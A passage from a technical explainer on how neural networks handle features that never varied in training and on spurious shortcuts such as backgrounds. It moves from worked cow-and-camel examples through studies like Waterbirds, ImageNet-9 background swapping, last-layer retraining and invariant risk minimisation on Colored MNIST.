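Preprocessing often determines whether a feature's value is zero. Many engineers subtract each feature's training average before training. Here that would turn the constant 2 into 0, so the weight would stay at zero and the later change to 5 would have no effect.

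### Weight decay and Adam

*Weight decay* is a form of regularisation that shrinks every weight a little at each step. A weight that receives no other update then follows

w_T = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ · w₀

after T steps, where λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the frozen 0.3 in the first example falls below 0.2 after about 4,100 steps, which is enough to give (1, −5) a positive score. After 50,000 steps it is about 0.002. The weight has moved, but the training examples still had no part in it. The engineer who chose λ has in effect decided that unseen features should not matter.

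In the second example, if the engineer applies decay to the intercept as well as to every weight, w₂ ends up near 0.4, because the constant feature helps fit the data. If the engineer exempts the intercept from decay, as is common, the intercept gradually comes to supply the whole constant term and w₂ goes to zero.

Many engineers train large networks with *Adam*, which divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradients. If a feature was always zero in training, every gradient for its weight is zero, and so is the rescaled update. Adam therefore leaves the weight where it started, as plain gradient descent does.

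The result changes when the direction without variation combines several input numbers. Suppose the training inputs are (2, 1) with target +1 and (−2, −1) with target −1. These inputs don't vary along the perpendicular direction (1, −2). Plain gradient descent from zero moves the weights along (2, 1) and ends at (0.4, 0.2). With Adam, the first weight's gradient is always twice the second's, but the rescaling removes that difference, so both weights grow at the same rate and end at (⅓, ⅓).

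Both models fit the training data. For the test input (6, −7), which is (2, 1) plus four times (1, −2), the model trained with plain gradient descent still gives +1, while the one trained with Adam gives −⅓. The Adam-trained model started with no response to the direction (1, −2) and acquired one during training, even though the training data never varied in that direction.

The constant feature and the intercept in the second example form such a diagonal pair. The table compares the models that different procedures produce from those two training examples when each starts from zero.

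| Procedure | Weight on constant feature | Intercept | Change in output when the feature goes from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.4 | 0.2 | +1.2 |
| Adam | 0.33 | 0.33 | +1.0 |
| Gradient descent after subtracting the training average | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient descent with weight decay on all but the intercept, after long training | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 |

*On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) compared plain gradient descent with Adam and a related method on 100 randomly generated datasets for each setting. Adam and the related method did not reach the minimum-norm solution, yet in some settings they were more accurate on new data than plain gradient descent, which put every example in the same class.

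*Subspace Networks* (2025) seems to show the opposite. It proves that if all the gradients for a layer lie in one fixed subspace, then under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the parts of the weights outside that subspace fade over time. The proof limits how far Adam's rescaling can turn an update away from the subspace, and the limit depends on how unequal the rescaling factors are. In the two-number example, the factors differ by a factor of two, which is enough to turn the update noticeably. The result is more relevant to large layers whose gradients are all similar in size.

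### Weight sharing in convolutions

Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers. A convolution applies one small set of weights, called a filter, to every patch of the image. Saha and colleagues show that a filter's updates lie in the span of these patches. If yellow tags appeared only in the left half of the training photographs, a filter that learned to detect them there would also detect them in the right half of new photographs.

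Weight sharing also makes an unused direction unlikely in the first layer. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels supplies about 50,000 patches. Patches from ordinary photographs will vary along all 27 directions. The top-left pixel that is always red therefore has no frozen weight of its own in such a network. The filter learns its response to yellow from yellow patches elsewhere in the images, perhaps of sand or straw.

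Frozen weights can reappear in a later layer if it has a separate weight for each position, because the weight for "yellow at the top left" then receives an input that never varies. In tabular data, the problem arises in the first layer, because each category often has its own column. Dropping categories missing from training, as Aaronson and colleagues did with their census data, has the same effect as setting their weights to zero by hand.

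### Random starting weights in wider networks

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends the first worked example to networks with a hidden layer. The network has d inputs and m hidden *ReLU* units, each of which outputs its sum z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The training inputs vary in only d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ perpendicular directions unused. Gradient descent trains the first-layer weights, which start at random values with variance 1/d, while the output weights stay fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m.

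The question is how steeply the trained network's output changes when an input moves off the training subspace. At a given input, the slope in the unused directions is a sum over the k units that are active there. Each contributes its output weight times the frozen part of its first-layer weights. The frozen part has a squared length of about ℓ/d, and the squared output weight is 1/m. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared lengths simply add up, to about kℓ/(md). The theorem allows a margin of a factor of two. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the slope is at least

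√(kℓ / (2md)).

If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, the bound is √(1/8), or about 0.35. The formula depends only on these two fractions, so widening the network or training it longer doesn't make the bound smaller. A shift of length 3 in the steepest unused direction would change the output by about 1 if the slope stayed constant. For comparison, an input with 784 numbers of typical size 1 has length 28.

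Melamed and colleagues acknowledge that a steep slope at one point does not prove that the answer will flip. They also prove that a single unused direction exists along which a large enough shift flips the answer for any input in the training subspace. This second theorem requires far more unused directions than hidden units. With ten hidden units and 10,000 inputs, it requires about 4,000 unused directions.

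These results concern adversarial changes, in which someone looks for the most damaging direction. An ordinary new feature has a weaker effect. With 784 inputs, half the units active and half the directions unused, changing a single unused input by 1 typically changes the output by only about 0.025. An ear tag occupying one such input would rarely matter by itself. Frozen random weights become dangerous in practice when a new feature takes large values, when many unused inputs change together, or when someone deliberately chooses the change.

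Both remedies from the small examples also apply here. Starting the first-layer weights at a smaller scale reduces the slope in proportion, and weight decay multiplies the upper bound on the slope by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks, using handwritten digits restricted to 32 dimensions. For each of 200 digits, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. Smaller initial weights made the networks more robust to changes off the training subspace but had almost no effect on robustness to changes within it.

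Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. For the MNIST digits, 86 of 784 directions account for 90% of the variation and 153 account for 95%. The images vary only slightly along the remaining directions, so the weights on those directions receive small updates. In practice, weights therefore range from well trained to nearly frozen.

Their theorems also keep the output weights fixed. When later layers learn too, the effect of a frozen first-layer weight on the output can grow or shrink. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 0.3 on the ear tag, and the next layer multiplies the unit's output by 1. If the unit also helps to detect body shape, training may raise that multiplier to 3. The tag's effect on the output then triples from 0.3 to 0.9, even though no animal in the training data had a tag.

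*Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (Chatterji and Long, 2023) analyses this effect in networks with many layers but no activation functions. Within the span of the training inputs, a network that fits the data exactly computes the same function as the minimum-norm solution, however many layers it has. Outside the span, its response depends on the starting weights and on how the later layers changed during training. In simulations with three layers, larger starting weights led to larger errors on new data. Chatterji and Long explain that a random start is usually a poor guess at the true function, although it may occasionally be a good one.

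### Directions that training leaves alone

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured how much a network's final weights depend on its starting weights. They used the *training Jacobian*, a table of derivatives that gives the change in each final weight for a small change in each starting weight. In the first worked example, the first weight ends at 1 wherever it starts, so its derivative is 0, while the second weight ends where it started, so its derivative is 1.

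Belrose and Scherlis calculated how changes to the starting weights affect the final weights in a network with 4,810 weights that learned to recognize digits in small images. Training left a change almost unaltered along about 3,000 directions in the space of weights, amplified it along roughly 500 others, and partly cancelled it along about 750.

They then shifted the finished network's weights along each direction and recorded how much its predictions changed. Shifts along the 3,000 preserved directions had almost no effect on ordinary test digits, but on digits with inverted colours and images of random noise, their effects were comparable to those of shifts along other directions. The span argument predicts this pattern, which appears here in a network with a hidden layer and all its weights trained. Much of what remains of the initial weights has little effect on predictions for familiar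 inputs but does affect predictions for unfamiliar ones.

The preserved directions depended much more on the images than on the labels. Shuffling the labels left them largely in place, whereas training on random noise, which varies in every direction, left very few. The network was tiny by current standards because the calculation requires much more computation as the number of weights grows. A partial version of the experiment used a network more than ten times larger, which is still small. Inverted digits and noise are also extreme changes, and the experiment did not test otherwise normal images with just one new feature added.

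In an earlier experiment, Poggio and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, until it classified every training image correctly. They then added random noise to all the weights every 100 passes through the data and continued training. The training loss returned to its old level each time, but the loss on ordinary test images kept rising. Further training had repaired only the damage that raised the training loss. Unlike the shifts along preserved directions, this noise affected every direction and built up over many rounds, which may be why the loss rose even on images similar to the training ones.

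### When networks drop a bit that never varied

In all these cases, the first layer's weights still depend partly on their random initial values. Under other conditions, training leads networks to a more predictable default. In 2023, Abbe and coauthors studied what they called *generalisation on the unseen*, in which the training data includes every input from one part of the input space and none from another. Their inputs were strings of bits coded as +1 and −1.

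Suppose the true rule is x₁ · x₂, and x₂ is +1 in every training example. The rules "x₁" and "x₁ · x₂" then agree on all the training data, as do "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour". Abbe and coauthors found that several kinds of network learn the *minimum-degree* rule, the polynomial that fits the data while multiplying the fewest variables together. Here that rule is x₁, so the network leaves out x₂ and is wrong whenever x₂ is −1.

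Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions*, give a case where neither bit is constant. The true rule is again x₁ · x₂, but in each training example at least one of the two bits is +1. On those examples, x₁ · x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has a lower degree. When both bits are −1, the true answer is +1 but the minimum-degree rule gives −3.

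Abbe and coauthors proved the result for random feature models, in which the hidden layer keeps its random weights and only the output layer learns. Gradient descent from zero then finds the minimum-norm output weights, which favors low-degree terms because they need smaller weights. For example, if the hidden weights are around 0.1, a unit's response to x₁ is proportional to 0.1, but its response to the product x₁ · x₂ is proportional to 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. Building the product therefore requires output weights about ten times as large.

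The same preference appeared in diagonal linear networks, a simplified model common in theoretical work, and in some Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. With larger learning rates, some networks learned a "leaky" version that kept part of the higher-degree terms. Abbe and coauthors also proposed that the preference explains why models trained on short inputs often fail on longer ones, since the extra positions never varied in training.

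The preference is less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin and colleagues consider a target that is always 1, with x₁ fixed at 1 in training and every other input taking at least three values. The minimum-degree answer is the constant 1. A random feature model with a quadratic activation function instead approaches

⅖ · x₁ + ⅗

as it grows. If x₁ changes to −1, the output falls from 1 to 0.2. As in the second worked example, the model has divided the work between a true constant and a feature that merely happened to be constant. Their experiments with Transformers on such inputs produced minimum-degree rules in some cases and higher-degree rules in others. A claim that networks ignore features that never varied therefore holds for particular architectures and ways of coding the input, and not for networks in general.

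### How hidden layers lose features they have seen

A hidden unit acts as a detector when it responds strongly to some pattern. Its weights follow the same update rule as before, but its error term δᵢ is also multiplied by the weight on the unit's output and the slope of its activation function. For a ReLU unit, that slope is 0 whenever the unit is inactive.

By chance, a network may contain a unit that an ear tag would activate but no training photograph does. The unit's incoming weights get no gradient updates because its slope is always 0 during training, and its outgoing weight gets none because its output is always 0. These weights keep their starting values unless weight decay shrinks them, and the first photograph of a tagged animal activates the unit.

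When a feature varies in the training data, training strengthens its detector only if that reduces the errors. Suppose every animal now wears a yellow or blue tag, and both colours are equally common on cows and camels. We code body shape and tag colour as +1 or −1 and train a linear model to predict shape, starting with a weight of 0 on shape and 0.3 on tag colour. The tag weight now causes errors on the training photographs, so with a step size of 0.1 it falls from 0.3 to about 0.013 in 30 steps and continues towards zero. The model learns from these photographs that tag colour does not matter, which it could not learn when no animal wore a tag.

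This is the right outcome for the original task, but it can cause problems if farmers later start giving yellow tags only to cows. Engineers often adapt a network by retraining only its last layer, which can use only what the hidden layers pass on. If training and weight decay have removed the hidden layers' response to tag colour, the retrained last layer cannot use it. A feature that was seen but useless in training can then be as unavailable as one that was never seen.

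A useful feature can also get too little weight when another feature removes the errors first. In the original table of 1,000 photographs, body shape and ground colour are coded as ±1 and agree in 990. A linear model that starts at zero and learns with a step size of 0.1 has weights of about 0.53 on shape and 0.47 on ground after 30 steps. Only the other ten photographs push the two weights apart, so progress from there is about 99 times slower. After 3,000 steps, the weights are 0.999 and 0.001.

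If the ground is a stronger signal, coded as ±2, a cow on sand scores about −0.45 after the same 30 steps, so the model classifies it as a camel. Enough further training fixes this error too, because the ten photographs contain the information needed to correct it. If training stopped early, the model would still rely on the ground.

In deeper networks, the choice of optimiser can affect which features the network relies on. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent, which is plain gradient descent run on a few examples at a time. In one task, handwritten digits came with a coloured patch that correlated with the correct answer in training. When the researchers reversed this correlation in the test, the networks trained with Adam did better. The paper argues that stochastic gradient descent tends to learn the simplest feature that fits, while Adam learns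 a richer set of features.

That advantage may depend on how the data are arranged. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) finds that Adam's preference for richer models depends on the geometry of the data. Plain gradient descent does not depend on the choice of axes when its starting weights favour no direction, because rotating all the inputs rotates the weights it learns in the same way.

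## Controlled experiments on background and colour shortcuts

In the cow and camel table, body shape alone gives the correct label for every photograph. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why models trained in the ordinary way still rely on the ground. One of two existing explanations was that the core feature, here body shape, is noisy, so the background adds information it lacks. The other was *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to use whichever predictive feature is easiest to extract. Both apply to some datasets, but neither explains why a model would use the background when the animal's outline is clear and easy to detect.

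To exclude them, Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks that meet five conditions, which together leave no obvious reason for a learner to fail. The core feature completely determines the label, and its distribution is the same in training and test. The spurious feature is independent of the core feature within each class and takes only two values in training. The model receives the two features as separate inputs.

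### Four points that produce no failure

We again code body shape and ground colour as ±1, with +1 for a cow and for green, so every photograph falls on one of four points. A *maximum-margin classifier* is the linear rule whose weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. Under some conditions, gradient descent with the logistic loss approaches this rule if training continues forever.

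Let w be the weight on shape and v the weight on the ground. A cow on grass requires w + v ≥ 1, and a cow on sand requires w − v ≥ 1. If v is not zero, one of these conditions forces w above 1, so the smallest solution is w = 1 and v = 0. The proportion of cows on sand makes no difference, because one such photograph imposes the same condition as a thousand. The classifier therefore ignores the ground, even though the dataset seems to capture the cow and camel problem.

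### The geometric skew

The four points leave out the variation within each class. Suppose a detector gives each animal a shape score, positive for cows and negative for camels. In the 990 photographs with the usual ground, a few animals are half hidden, and the least clear cow and camel score only 0.5 and −0.5. The ten animals on unusual ground are all in plain view, with scores of at least 5 in absolute value.

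A rule based on shape alone needs a weight of 2 to bring the least clear animals up to the margin of 1. Weights of 0.4 on shape and 0.8 on the ground also work. The half-hidden cow on grass scores 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.8 = 1, and a clear cow on sand scores at least 0.4 · 5 − 0.8 = 1.2. The norm of these weights is about 0.89 instead of 2, so the maximum-margin classifier uses the ground. If a half-hidden cow later appears on sand, it scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the classifier labels it a camel.

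Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*: fitting only the minority by shape takes much smaller weights than fitting everything by shape. Let r be the ratio of the two norms,

r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖,

where w_min is the smallest shape-only rule that fits the minority and w_all is the smallest that fits all the training data. For a spurious feature coded as ±1, the maximum-margin weight on it, w_sp, satisfies

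1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

The full theorem adds small correction terms to the lower bound. In the example, r = 0.2/2 = 0.1, which gives bounds of 0.37 and 9, and the actual weight is 0.8. These bounds are too wide to predict the weight, but they show the direction of the effect. As the minority shrinks, r approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. When r is close to 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero. Reversing the ground changes a score by 2w_sp, so a weight above 0.5 is enough to misclassify an animal that only just met the margin.

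The argument depends on the norm growing with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth for linear classifiers on handwritten digits and on small photographs from CIFAR-10. They do not derive it, but suspect it occurs because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. A half-hidden animal, for example, is unlikely to appear among ten photographs but will probably appear among 990.

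### The statistical skew

Because training always stops, a second problem arises even in the four-point dataset, which has no geometric skew. At the start, every example has about the same loss. If p is the share of training examples in which the ground matches the animal, the first updates therefore push the ground weight up in proportion to p − (1 − p). For the table of 1,000 photographs, p is 0.99 and the push is 0.98, nearly as strong as the push on shape.

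With the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss, and very small steps from zero, Nagarajan and colleagues solve for the weights exactly:

w_shape + w_ground = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_shape − w_ground = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t),

where t is the training time. With p = 0.99, these equations give the following weights.

| Training time t | Weight on shape | Weight on ground | Ground weight divided by shape weight |
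|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 3.20 | 2.10 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 7.60 | 2.30 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.20 | 2.30 | 0.19 |

Under the exponential loss, the ground weight rises towards ½ · ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 2.30, and stays there. Its share falls only because the shape weight keeps growing, and this decline is slow, as 1/ln t. Squared error, used in the previous section, removes the ground weight much faster because it also penalises scores that are too high. The exponential loss has no such penalty, and its gradients shrink as the scores grow.

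Relying on the ground does not always cause errors. The shape weight exceeds the ground weight throughout the table, so the model always classifies a cow on ordinary sand correctly. At t = 10,000, however, a ground signal about 3.4 times as strong as in training would reverse the answer.

To look for the same effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to remove the geometric skew. They made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched its label and one with a mismatched feature. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stays the same. In tests on digits and on CIFAR-10, networks trained on this unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set without duplicates. Even the balanced CIFAR-10 set did not make networks fully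 robust, which the researchers take as a hint of further causes specific to neural networks.

Repeating the five cows on sand removes the statistical skew but leaves the geometric one, because the copies show the same five cows.

### Image tests with and without a tied colour

In one test of the geometric argument, Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines across CIFAR-10 images, with one pattern for each of the ten classes. The pattern matched the class in half the training images. When they broke this link at test time, the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, fell by at least 10%.

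In two other tests, no visible colour correlated with the label. In the first, every training image had the same line in its third colour channel. Brightening the line at test time, as a camera fault might, cut accuracy by at least 27%. The line's brightness was an unseen feature because it never varied in training, yet this network's predictions depended on it far too much.

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a faint copy of the photograph that lay under the line in the same channel, which the network had learned to use. A brighter line passed through the same weights and disturbed the result. When they erased the photograph from that channel as a control, leaving only the line, brightening the line did no harm. The damage therefore came from weights that training had adjusted to use the photograph, not from random weights that training had left unchanged. Training on a mixture of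 vertical and horizontal lines also made the network less sensitive to the change in brightness.

The second test used 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, nearly all tinted blue. About 20 were tinted green, so tint varied slightly, but it had no link to the animal. On a test set of only green photographs, a ResNet's accuracy dropped by at least 20%.

Subtracting the green channel from the blue one leaves a fainter copy of the photograph if the image is bluish, and a photographic negative if it is greenish. A rule based on this difference works for nearly all the training photographs but fails on the green ones. Adding the two channels would have given the same picture under either tint, but the blue photographs give a model no reason to use the sum rather than the difference. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training photographs were green.

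### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built what became the standard benchmark for this problem. They cut birds out of labelled photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The network had to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appeared against an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest. Waterbirds on land, the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, made up 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the test set, each kind of bird was split evenly between the backgrounds.

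Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds. With ordinary training, the network averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images when each group was weighted by its share of the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst group. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It fitted these exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones, much as we would expect from the geometric argument.

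Worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7% when training stopped after only a few passes through the data, and to 21.3% with a very strong penalty on large weights. In both cases, the network no longer fitted all its training images and got the rare ones wrong. Both kinds of regularisation helped only when combined with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss.

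### Swapping backgrounds in ordinary photographs

The 95% correlation in Waterbirds is artificial, so the dataset cannot show how much networks rely on backgrounds after training on ordinary photographs. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Noise or Signal* using ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They pasted each object onto the background of another photograph, either from the same class or from a random class. Both versions have rough edges from the pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, isolates the effect of a misleading background.

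The gap ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine classes. Networks trained on images with the object removed still classified 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found one that made the network answer with the background's class.

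Using up to sixteen times as many training photographs improved accuracy but barely changed the gap, as one would expect if the extra photographs repeat the usual pairings of objects and backgrounds. Training on random pairings nearly closed the gap, because the background no longer predicted the object. The network trained this way was 17.3 points more accurate than the ordinary one on randomly paired test images, but somewhat less accurate on unaltered photographs.

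The loss on unaltered photographs shows that relying on background can help. Xiao and colleagues note that people also use context, especially when an object is blurred. Their more accurate networks made better use of backgrounds and were also less easily misled by them.

### Learned but underweighted

A network that fails on waterbirds in a forest may not have learned to recognise the birds, or may recognise them but give the forest too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities by testing networks on birds on a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy for four versions of the training data.

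| Training images | Test birds on land and water | Test birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The second and third networks recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the first, so they had learned the core feature even when no training image separated it from the background. The networks' scores for a complete image were close to the sum of their scores for the bird and for the background, which suggests that the two features contributed almost independently, but with the wrong weights.

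The network in the last row saw no real backgrounds during this stage of training. When they appeared in the test, its worst-group accuracy fell from 95.5% to 75.2%, about the same level as for the network trained on the 95% correlation, even though its own training set had no spurious correlation. However, the network had seen many backgrounds in its earlier ImageNet training and probably retained its responses to them.

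Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a repair they call deep feature reweighting. They kept the trained network except for its last layer, and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from all four groups. On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Their starting worst-group accuracy is well above the 60.0% in the original study, so results from different studies are not directly comparable.

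Waterbirds is a favourable case because these networks had already learned a lot about birds from ImageNet. A harder test used networks trained from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half, which defined the label, showed something harder to recognise, such as a car or a truck. Shah and coauthors had used such images in 2020 to demonstrate extreme simplicity bias, in which networks used only the easy digit when both halves always agreed in training. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this, and their networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group of mismatched images.

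Under such a perfect tie, simplicity bias leads the learner to favour the simpler feature by default. Even then, when the bottom half contained digits or clothing, training a new last layer on balanced data recovered high accuracy. This worked much less well for cars and trucks, but accuracy came close to the best achievable when 1% of the training images broke the tie.

Later work found limits to last-layer retraining. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) concluded from medical data that the method can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group between training and test, the method's accuracy on coloured digits fell substantially.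 Retraining on balanced groups corrects the weights only for the kinds of examples in those groups.

Some of the reliance on shortcuts also comes from layers before the last one. ImageNet-trained networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with scrambled textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

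### Features unrelated to the label

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can fail on new backgrounds even when the background never predicted the label. Underweighting cannot explain such a failure. In their model, core features determine the label, and background features vary independently of both. The background values lie between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 at test time.

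The cause is that ReLU units switch off. Consider a hidden unit that counts as evidence for "cow", and a background feature, such as brightness, that averages 0.5 for both animals. Each cow photograph that activates the unit increases its brightness weight in proportion to the photograph's brightness, and each camel photograph that activates it decreases the weight in the same way. If the unit responds to every photograph, the average change is ½ · 0.5 − ½ · 0.5 = 0. But training makes the unit respond mainly to cows. Once the camel photographs no longer contribute, the average change is ½ · 0.5 = 0.25, so the unit acquires a weight on brightness even though brightness does not help distinguish cows from camels.

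This does no harm in training. Suppose the unit adds a shape signal of 0.5 to a brightness of 0.5 and outputs 1. If brightness falls to −0.5 at test time, the unit outputs 0, although the shape has not changed. Zhang and colleagues prove that the training loss approaches zero while the test loss stays large, even with weight decay. They also prove that linear networks, whose units never switch off, do not learn the background in this way.

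Balancing the groups would not help here, because the background is already independent of the label. A new last layer can change the weight on the unit, but it cannot separate shape from brightness within the unit. The shift also differs from the one in Waterbirds, where the test images had the same kinds of backgrounds as the training images and only their pairing with the birds changed.

The experiments on large networks give less direct evidence than the proof. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal outputs of networks that perform well on new data, including CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The copies matched the originals on familiar data. On shifted versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half of the average gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals, and they did worse on wildlife photographs. If misleading correlations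 in the originals' outputs were the main problem, the copies and the originals should have been affected similarly. The results are therefore evidence against spurious correlation as the whole explanation, but they do not identify contamination as the cause.

### Background reliance in 2025 and 2026

The original Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 figures describe networks from 2020 or earlier, and newer networks do better on some tests. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) trained six networks of different sizes on a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut besides the background. With ordinary training, accuracy on the group where both shortcuts mislead rose from 54.7% to 85.4% with larger scale and more pretraining, but all six networks still used the shortcuts.

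Progress on ImageNet-9 is less clear. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compared three image encoders pretrained on captioned images, training only a linear classifier on top of each. All three lost 17 to 19 points when random backgrounds replaced the original ones. The table compares the best of them with two results from Xiao and colleagues.

| Network | Original photographs | Background from same class | Background from random class | Background gap |
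|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet (2020) | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes (2020) | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| LeVLJEPA encoder with a linear classifier (2026) | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 |

The 2026 encoder has the highest accuracy in every column, but its background gap is within the range that Xiao and colleagues reported six years earlier. The second row is the fairer comparison because the encoder's classifier learned only from the nine classes with their usual backgrounds.

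Pretraining does not reliably reduce the gap either. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found a larger gap in Transformers pretrained with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images, than in networks trained only on ImageNet with modern recipes. The paper's own model, which first selects the parts of the image that show the object and then classifies from those parts alone, had the smallest gap, at 2.4 points. Much larger networks had larger gaps, which suggests that design mattered more than size here.

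A *diffusion classifier*, a newer kind of image classifier, uses an image generator to reconstruct the picture under each candidate label and picks the label with the smallest error. The error is summed over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found the diffusion classifier more sensitive to altered backgrounds than a conventional baseline in every condition tested. With the background removed, its accuracy was 81.30%, compared with 97.14% for the baseline.

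Changing the training images is still effective. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a second network to separate objects from backgrounds, then recombines them into new training images. In a Waterbirds experiment with a vision Transformer and no minority images in training, this method improved worst-group accuracy by 44.3% over the next best method.

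## Tests of training on several environments at once

Background swapping works only if an engineer already knows that the background is the problem. Researchers have also looked for training methods that identify the misleading feature by comparing data from different environments. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% of those photographed in another. The link between grass and "cow" differs between the countries, but the link between a cow's shape and "cow" does not, which is a reason to rely on the shape and ignore the grass. Ordinary training pools the photographs, so it cannot use this difference.

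### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into an answer. It looks for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise Rᵉ(w∘Φ) within each environment e.

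Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. If Φ's output includes the colour of the ground, the best weight for that colour differs between the two countries, so no single w meets the condition.

Each condition is a training problem in its own right, which makes the full version hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version in which Φ produces the answer directly. They multiply its output by a number w, fixed at 1, and minimise

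Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that environment. The number λ sets how heavily a non-zero slope counts.

They tested this on *Colored MNIST*, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment. Unlike ground colour in the cow and camel table, colour predicts the training labels better than the core feature, shape, does.

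We can calculate the penalty by coding label, shape and colour as ±1 and using squared error. The average product of label and colour is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so a model that outputs c times the colour has slopes of 2c(c − 0.6) and 2c(c − 0.8). Pooled training on colour alone would choose c = 0.7, which gives slopes of +0.14 and −0.14. Only c = 0 makes both slopes zero. The average product of label and shape is 0.5 in both environments, so a model that outputs 0.5 times the shape has no penalty, while any mixture of shape and colour has one.

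Pooled training on both features gives colour a weight of about 0.60 and shape about 0.29, so colour determines the answer whenever the two disagree. The neural networks in the experiment behaved similarly.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
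| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

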